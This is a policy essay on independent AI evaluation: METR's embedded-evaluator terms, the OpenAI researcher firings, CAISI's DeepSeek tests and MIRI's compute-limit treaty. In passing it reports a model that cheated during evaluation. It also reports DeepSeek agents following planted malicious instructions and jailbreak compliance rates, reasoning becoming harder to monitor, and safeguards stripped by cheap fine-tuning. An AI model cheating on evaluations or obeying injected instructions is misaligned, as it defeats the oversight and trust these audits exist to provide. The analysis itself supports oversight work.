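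The White House seemed content to let the companies decide. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an official told Axios the companies had to agree among themselves on what they wanted, and that they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if they thought the situation was so dire. So the accord creates no body like the IAEA's Board of Governors. Because the company being evaluated decides what to do about the findings, there has been little room for the third sense of politicization, political decisions on those findings.

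### Who controls the published report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

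Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only redacted confidential information and did not seek to approve the full text.

Companies' fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company would reasonably want to know about both incidents before sharing its most valuable secrets.

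Anthropic and METR then reached terms that meet much of Amodei's promise. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in a lower tier and needs approval to publish.

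METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can influence a report without forbidding anything. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had not noticed the gaps, they would have written their report from partial records. Evaluators who see only what a company chooses to supply have the same problem as inspectors who rely on a government's intelligence.

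METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers learn whether the material they cannot see mattered. METR had included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

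METR and Redwood also told Reuters that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings but said their judgment calls in drafting and redacting were affected by a worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. Their statement is the best evidence so far of pressure on evaluators, the first sense of politicization, because it comes from the evaluators themselves. No one at OpenAI had to make a threat for this pressure to arise. The US Energy Department had shown a similar reluctance over Iraq in 2002 without an order. The pressure had limits, since the report was still damaging to OpenAI.

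Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, as saying that other evaluators have told her much the same: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

### METR's ties to the movement and the companies

Critics have also accused METR of bias, the fourth sense. Curi reports that they cite close ties between people at METR and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its main causes. They also cite ties to the companies METR evaluates. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing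 evaluation groups are too close to the top companies.

METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. It also said it had accepted no payment from OpenAI for the investigation. METR raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

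The two criticisms imply opposite errors, since an evaluator committed to a movement that fears AI might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends or family at the company might play it down. A critic who makes both criticisms needs to say which of METR's findings is wrong and in which direction. METR's record does not suggest that it favours the companies, since it reported that OpenAI's model had cheated and thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

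METR's reply about Christiano is only partly satisfying. METR did not say when it learned that he might join, which matters for the investigation, and the conflict will persist in anything it does at OpenAI from now on. The obvious remedy is for the investigator to stay out of that work. The small size of the field is harder to address. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating models. UNSCOM had a similar problem in Iraq when it borrowed its experts from interested governments.

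### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He and Balesni linked their dismissals to their dealings with outside evaluators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove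 that access nearly a year earlier. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied that it fires anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

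The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited these messages as a reason for firing them. OpenAI says that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not its only reason for the firings. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking anything to The Information.

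Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. A company that suspects a leak has good reason to investigate, and companies normally keep their reasons private in employment disputes. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled. The vanished messages, like Iraq's missing files, don't resolve the dispute, because they could have held secrets or ordinary conversation.

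The information OpenAI was protecting also mattered for safety. Balesni and Korbak had campaigned to keep models writing out their reasoning in a form that people can monitor. A new architecture (a model's internal design) could end that, so an evaluator would want to know about the change. Anthropic's agreement with METR keeps model architecture off limits too, so METR may have to judge from a model's behaviour whether its reasoning has become harder to follow.

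The dismissals were ordinary discipline if OpenAI's account is right, or pressure on the people evaluators depend on for information if the researchers are right. Either way, the effect on colleagues could be similar. Korbak, who has a stake in the dispute, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, which would be understandable when nobody has explained what is allowed. He wants clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that publishing such rules will be an early test of OpenAI's sincerity, because the company would have endorsed the researchers' recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them.

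The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull away from METR. That had not happened by 22 October, when OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

A week later, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom and why it was a fireable offence, and wanted answers by 13 November. All the signatories came from one party, but they were asking the factual questions that OpenAI had left open.

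### Rules to protect evaluators

More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter published on 18 September. The table lists its main conditions alongside the state laws.

| Protection | What it requires | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial control | Evaluators decide what to publish, subject to limited, temporary redactions | Pressure on evaluators |
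| Protection from retaliation | No retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Pressure on evaluators |
| Access | The same systems, data and staff as a company's own senior risk assessors | Partisan or selective information |
| Several evaluators | Organisations with different expertise, free to publish their disagreements | Selective information and accusations of bias |
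| Independence | No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no pay that depends on findings | Accusations of bias, and the conflicts behind them |
| California's two laws of 2026 | Standards for verification organisations, and a state registry of AI auditors | Accusations of bias |
| Illinois's law | Audits from 2028 | Pressure on evaluators, since a company can no longer refuse all audits |

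The letter's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. The letter also calls for candid private conversations with staff, which are unlikely if staff expect to be fired for them. Its signatories could fix this by extending the fourth condition to anyone who cooperates with an evaluation.

The conflict of interest people mention most is money. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic agrees that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. For now, it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to have Faculty, Accenture's AI business, work as an embedded evaluator.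 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. The Forum's condition is stricter, and whether Accenture meets it depends on what other business Accenture and Anthropic do together.

Pooled funding would not be enough to make evaluators independent. METR already had its own money when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and it still worried about whether developers would give it access again. Dependence on developers for access is therefore harder to remove than dependence on them for money, and only a legal duty to admit evaluators would remove it.

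California does not yet require embedded evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws in September with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require such evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the federal government license verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill, thinks that without licensing, evaluators who depend on the companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

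Illinois's requirement would stop a company from giving up audits after a bad report. But if the company can choose its auditor, it can still look for a lenient one, as bond sellers did. The scope of an audit also matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently defined them too narrowly to change employers' behavior much. Matt O'Shaughnessy, one of its authors, also warns that companies do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law.

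These rules mostly guard against pressure from companies. Licensing could even give a government a new way to pressure evaluators, because officials who dislike an evaluator's findings might threaten its licence. An independent licensing body with published criteria would reduce that risk.

### The American assessment of DeepSeek

The best example of a government evaluating a foreign company's models is the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. As Trump's AI Action Plan directed, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had developed with universities and federal agencies. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which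 anyone can download and run.

CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American models on nearly everything. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

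The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected in an essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that CAISI had presented weak safeguards as a security threat without finding any malicious code in the models. His criticism of the presentation is fair. A model that is easy to jailbreak is a problem for anyone who builds a product on it, but weak safeguards are not evidence that DeepSeek meant harm. The test of political narratives was also one-sided, because it covered only the Chinese government's narratives and not Washington's.

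CAISI's role comes closest to the second sense, partisan information, because a government was judging its rival's product and had an interest in the result. Lutnick also used the findings politically in his announcement. Neither is a reason to think that CAISI's scores were wrong. DeepSeek or anyone else could rerun the public benchmarks on the same weights, whereas Iran could never check the intelligence against it in this way. Outsiders could not rerun the private benchmarks, and DeepSeek could not fully repeat the tests of GPT-5 and Opus 4, which are closed models that run on their owners' terms.

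### Rivals as reviewers

In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Curi reports that some people think this is unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. Such an arrangement is difficult even among American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's models before the recent incidents, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

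Mutual review would deliberately rely on information from partisan sources. A rival has the skill and the motive to find real faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to learn trade secrets. Its accusations would therefore need independent confirmation, while its reassurances would be more credible because a Chinese laboratory, for example, would gain little by declaring an American model safe. Reviewers might still go easy on each other if both wanted to avoid regulation.

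Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry, but the statement did not create any inspectors, and no international inspectorate for AI has yet been tested. METR has worked in companies that invited it, and CAISI tested models that DeepSeek had already released for free. Neither has had to demand entry to a foreign laboratory, or report to governments that might impose sanctions or go to war over its findings. The evidence on how governments treat inspectors in that position still comes from Iraq and Iran.

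## Whether a ban would remove the need for such judgments

Governments could prohibit the most dangerous AI work instead of sending assessors to judge how safely companies do it. The argument that this would protect inspectors from political disputes has three premises:

1. When inspectors must judge what an activity is for, or whether it is safe enough, the parties with most at stake attack or try to influence the judgment.
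2. Nobody can audit a lawful AI laboratory without making judgments of this kind.
3. Under a ban, the activity itself is the violation, so inspectors only have to establish that it took place.

If all three are true, a ban would reduce the problem, though not remove it, because every rule needs some interpretation. Negotiators would still have to judge what is dangerous, but they would do so in general terms, before anyone stood accused. Inspectors would then apply the rule to facts that the accused could also check. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* followed this reasoning in 1946 when it proposed to make a national plutonium reactor illegal "without respect to the use he says he plans to make of it". The reasoning also fits what happened in July 2019, when governments that agreed on little else about Iran accepted the IAEA's measurement of its uranium.

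### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt this development, possibly for decades.

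Proponents want a ban mainly because they expect superintelligence to be catastrophic. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. But proponents also make a version of the argument that a ban would reduce the need for judgment. Treaties often contain numerical caps, they write, "preempting disputes that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language".

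The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, and the researchers say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a proxy for danger.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
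| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban would apply to models that are already common. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and their owners could keep running them.

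Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so the draft also controls the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would have 120 days to find and declare all such clusters. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster would need a very long time to break the main limit.

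The draft also forbids some research, because better methods can make up for less computing power. The ban covers improvements to general-purpose training that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing power needed. It also covers ways of training on scattered chips and the design of more efficient AI chips.

### Which questions become factual

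The draft would turn some of an auditor's hardest questions into matters of fact, though other questions would still require judgment. An inspector who found that a company had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model would not have to decide whether the model was safe or whether the company meant well.

| Question | What inspectors could establish | What someone would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
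| Did training exceed the limit? | How many operations the chips performed | Whether several stages count as one run |
| Is there an undeclared cluster? | Whether the chips are there and how they connect | Whether secret intelligence is good enough to justify a search |
| What is a declared data centre doing? | Whether its chips are on, and often whether they are training a model | Whether an existing model is doing forbidden research |
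| Is a research project forbidden? | Who worked on it and what they produced | Whether it would significantly improve general-purpose AI |
| Does an exemption apply? | Whether the authorities granted one | Whether the activity is safe enough to deserve it |

The draft does not specify whether to add up the operations from successive training runs on the same model. Its definition of training is broad and includes fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with additional training. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then fine-tunes it in five runs of 9 × 10^22 each. The first run is below its limit of 10^24 and the others are below theirs of 10^23, yet the total is 1.35 × 10^24. Negotiators could close this gap with an accounting rule. The Iran deal needed such rules for uranium in waste and heavy water in Oman, and they caused arguments, but a rule about what to add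 up is much easier to write in advance than a rule about what an engineer intended.

A ban also suits undeclared data centres, because inspectors can visit a building and see whether it contains the chips, but finding the building is difficult. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could hide a data centre by building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or using domestically made chips.

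A ban therefore makes a discovery easy to interpret, but it does not help inspectors show that there is nothing to find. They would have to search a whole country for a small, concealable activity, as they did in Iraq. A simple prohibition can fail completely to detect violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Biological Weapons Convention had no formal inspection process, and how the Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme secret until defectors exposed it.

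Inside a declared data centre, inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing ordinary use. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared calculations and compare the results. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off. That is a sensible default because anyone present can check whether a chip has power.

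However, an existing model might do forbidden work without any new training. Scher and colleagues considered this danger small in August 2025, when current models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence. They conceded that checking for such work would be much harder than checking for training. Their assumption has since weakened. By October 2026, METR was tentatively attributing most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. If a model can help invent better training methods, inspectors will have to find out whether a copy writing code in a permitted data centre is working on hospital software or on the next model. The chips and the model would be the same in both cases, so inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work.

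The research rules require even more interpretation. The draft encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. But a cheaper way to train a model to read X-rays might also work for general-purpose models, and its inventors might not know that it does. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is a challenge for verification.

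To enforce these rules, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the coalition would track where those researchers work. It could also place auditors from both countries inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden research. These auditors would resemble the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, except that rival governments would employ them. They would judge the purpose of research that looks lawful, and far more than a company's reputation would be at stake.

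The exemptions bring back judgments of safety. The coalition's technical body could approve training for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else its Director-General considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. In the band below the limit, it could order a pause if a model showed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. Both decisions would need something very like a safety audit. Removing the exemptions would make the rule clearer, but it would also ban useful work that probably endangers nobody.

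### How the compute limit loses its meaning

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is precise, but what a company can build with 10^24 FLOP changes as researchers find more efficient methods. If a given capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

C / r^t.

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of threefold improvement a year. The table also shows what would happen to a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today if the improvement were sixfold a year.

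| Years from now | Improving 3 times a year | Improving 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP |

After three years at the lower rate, a developer could match a model forbidden today with less than 4 percent of the computing it requires now. The run would still need approval, because it would exceed 10^22 FLOP. At the higher rate, the run would need neither approval nor a report, and 16 H100s could finish it in about three and a half days. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

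The chip limit would have to fall too. After three years of threefold annual improvement, about 0.6 of an H100 could do what 16 do today, so inspectors would have to track single chips. Scher and colleagues recognise that if this trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible. This is their main reason for restricting research, which they admit is "normally a bad idea".

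An effective ban on research would slow the erosion a great deal, and the figures above assume no such ban. But the clear numerical limit would then depend on the research ban, which is the vaguest part of the agreement. If forbidden research continued in secret, training runs under the limit would become more dangerous. Progress before the agreement takes effect also matters, because one year of threefold improvement would let a developer match the training of DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding 10^24 FLOP.

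So someone has to revise the limit, which requires judging how dangerous models have become. Under the draft, the technical body would test models from the monitored band for this purpose. Its testers would face the same questions METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, including what to do when a model cheats. The Director-General could lower the limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would be the Council's first members, and either could refuse approval.

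This veto matters because the limit would weaken if it were not updated. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology by consensus, and other governments have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. A country that wanted a looser AI ban could likewise get one over time by refusing each revision.

The starting figure is also a political choice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several proposals. Bilge's would prohibit development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times the MIRI limit. Another, by Cass-Beggs and others, would prohibit it above a level of "unacceptable risk", so enforcing the ban would still require a full judgment of safety. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is also an estimate, but it does not go out of date the way a compute limit does, because the compute needed for a given AI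 capability falls by two-thirds every year.

The planners of 1946 warned that an agency with only police functions would soon "not know enough to be able to recognize new elements of danger", and wanted the international authority to do the dangerous development itself. The MIRI draft assigns its technical body research on verification, but inspectors would still have to recognise forbidden advances in a field where most lawful work had stopped, and they might easily miss one.

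### Who would decide a dispute

A government that suspected a violation would first ask the accused state for an explanation, due within five days. It could then take the matter to the Executive Council. The Council could send inspectors to a suspected site based on "credible information", and the host would have to admit them within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

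The Council would act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, could find Iran in non-compliance over the objections of Russia and China. Scher and colleagues have a practical reason for requiring consensus, since neither the United States nor China would be likely to join an agreement that the other could turn against it. But a country outside the Council could reasonably complain that the rules are strict for everyone except the two states most able to break them.

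To compensate, the United States and China would each run their own verification with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Under Article XII, a member could also act alone to sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The member would need "credible evidence" that a state was carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to.

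The harshest measure in the agreement would thus depend on one government's judgment of another's intentions, probably based on secret intelligence. To limit this problem, the draft provides that other states "shall" assume a state is aiming for superintelligence if its AI development is unauthorised and exceeds the training limits. Inspectors who have proved the excess then do not have to prove intent. But the rule does not cover an undeclared cluster that has not yet trained anything, or a plan that a spy reports.

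Scher and colleagues count the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 among the precedents for such action. After those strikes, the IAEA lost track of uranium it had measured. Bombing a data centre could likewise destroy the records that would show whether the suspicion was right. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but if it kept to its consensus rule, it could not find fault with the United States or China without that country's consent.

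### The evidence from Iraq

The near-total ban on Iraq made its attempt to buy the aluminium tubes illegal whatever they were for, but governments still disputed their purpose. In January 2003, the Washington Post (2003) described a debate in Washington in which officials and scientists argued over Iraq's intent. Five days later, ElBaradei was still explaining the tubes' possible uses, telling the Associated Press that altering them for enrichment would be expensive, slow and detectable. Fox News carried the interview under a headline about the possible nuclear use.

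A defender of bans could reasonably reply that the tubes were ordinary industrial goods that might have been evidence of the forbidden activity, not the activity itself. If inspectors had found a working enrichment plant in Iraq, nobody would have needed to ask what it was for. On this view, the ban worked for the activities it clearly covered, and the trouble came from dual-use goods.

The case of Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile supports the reply. According to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, the missile had exceeded the Security Council's 150 km limit in 13 of 40 tests. Iraq argued that it was within the permitted range. In February 2003 UN inspectors called in experts from seven countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia, China and France, whose calculations contradicted Iraq's claim. Iraq gave way, and inspectors had supervised the destruction of 72 missiles by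 the time they were about to leave (UN News, *UN inspectors supervise destruction of more banned Iraqi missiles*).

The experts had to make a technical judgment, since most of the tests had stayed within the limit, but they did not have to decide what Iraq wanted the missile for. Governments that disagreed about the war accepted the result. Assessing the tubes took longer and never produced that kind of agreement. Destroying the missile did not prevent the war, so answering a question with a clear rule does not necessarily resolve the larger dispute.

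The reply is weaker as a forecast for AI, because inspectors will usually find indirect signs of a forbidden activity before they find the activity itself. A state secretly training a huge model will try to hide the training, and outsiders are more likely to notice chips, electricity use, purchases or the movements of researchers, all of which can have lawful explanations. The MIRI draft deals with part of this problem by making an undeclared cluster of 40 H100s a violation in itself.

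The embargo on Iraq had also widened what was prohibited, but the dispute over the purpose of the aluminum tubes continued. The 40 chips might belong to a careless university department or to a secret national project. Few governments would bomb a university department, even if the treaty allowed it.

Politics can also affect how governments respond to factual findings, not just judgments of purpose. Governments treated South Korea's undeclared enrichment leniently but made a grievance of Iran exceeding its heavy water limit by a tenth of a tonne, though both were plain facts. How hard governments fight over a finding seems to depend more on its consequences than on whether it is factual. A ban on superintelligence would attach enormous consequences to its findings.

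The argument is still partly right. When the rule is clear, governments that dislike the outcome mostly argue about the response, which is their job, and have less reason to attack the inspectors' competence or honesty. They may also have fewer grounds for attack, since the director of an inspection agency can stretch the meaning of a word like "credible" but would find it harder to misstate the number of chips when both sides have counted them.

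### What a ban would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, but they think an uncontrolled race would create a greater danger of authoritarian rule.

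Restrictions can also push activity out of sight. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues this about models whose weights anyone can download, and cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 despite American export controls. He expects people to hide less of their activity when they have a lawful, supervised alternative. The MIRI draft gives chip owners one by letting them run existing models on monitored chips, but it has no comparable alternative for researchers whose whole field it would ban.

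Audits cost far less. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects regulation of the largest training runs to fall on five to ten companies and to add only a small fraction to their development costs. Mistaken judgments are the greater concern. An auditor who wrongly rates a model as dangerous delays a product, but one who wrongly rates it as safe might, if MIRI is right about superintelligence, contribute to an irreversible disaster.

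Sparing inspectors from political judgments is a weak argument for a ban. People who think the danger is small would not stop a science for decades to make inspection less controversial, while those who share MIRI's view of the danger would want the ban even if every finding caused a dispute. The argument is more useful for deciding how to write the rules.

### Bright lines at the top and audits below

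Several proposals combine a ban with audits. *Taking control* (2023) would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, regulate training between that level and a lower "danger threshold", and leave smaller runs unregulated. The MIRI draft has the same three layers. The main choice is therefore how dangerous an activity must be before governments ban it instead of relying on audits.

Belfield would use a compute threshold to trigger scrutiny rather than a ban. He takes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard. A company planning a larger training run would notify the government and submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators could later require their approval before training and again before release.

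He also describes checks that are more factual than most of an audit. In one, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer is late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the check reveals nothing about the content of the work. The claim about audits in the argument for a ban is therefore too strong, because auditors can verify a good deal about a lawful laboratory without judging safety. They must still judge safety when a regulator asks whether a model is fit for release.

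Belfield's threshold is meant to rise as the largest runs grow, so that it keeps catching only a few developers, whereas a prohibition's threshold has to fall as methods improve, or it will permit increasingly dangerous models. Negotiators who write both into one treaty should give each its own revision procedure. For the prohibition, a scheduled reduction that takes effect unless the parties agree to stop it would be safer than a fixed number that any member can refuse to lower. The schedule might be wrong, but a single member could no longer weaken the limit by blocking a revision.

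No compute threshold covers every risk. The European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities, which brings additional duties, and treats 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power. In one experiment, researchers did it with as few as ten training examples for less than $0.20. A rule about the size of training runs targets the creation of much more capable models, and governments would need other rules for the misuse of existing ones.

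The response to a violation matters as much as where the limit is set. Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on compliance, both for companies and, through an international agreement, for states. Withholding chips is a more usable penalty than war, and suppliers could do it in steps. The MIRI draft lists possible responses but leaves the choice to the Council. Negotiators could instead fix the first steps in advance. For example, a company that slightly exceeds the limit would stop the training run and accept extra monitoring, while a state that hides a large cluster would lose its chip imports until inspectors had accounted for every chip.

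A scale like this would have helped with Iran's heavy water, since everyone would have known that a tenth of a tonne called only for a correction. It would also give people more reason to dispute the finding itself, as Goldschmidt's similar proposal for the IAEA might. Disputed measurements should therefore go to experts from several countries, including some that doubt the accusation, as they did with the Al Samoud 2. The experts would decide how many operations a run used or how many chips a building held, and governments would judge intent.
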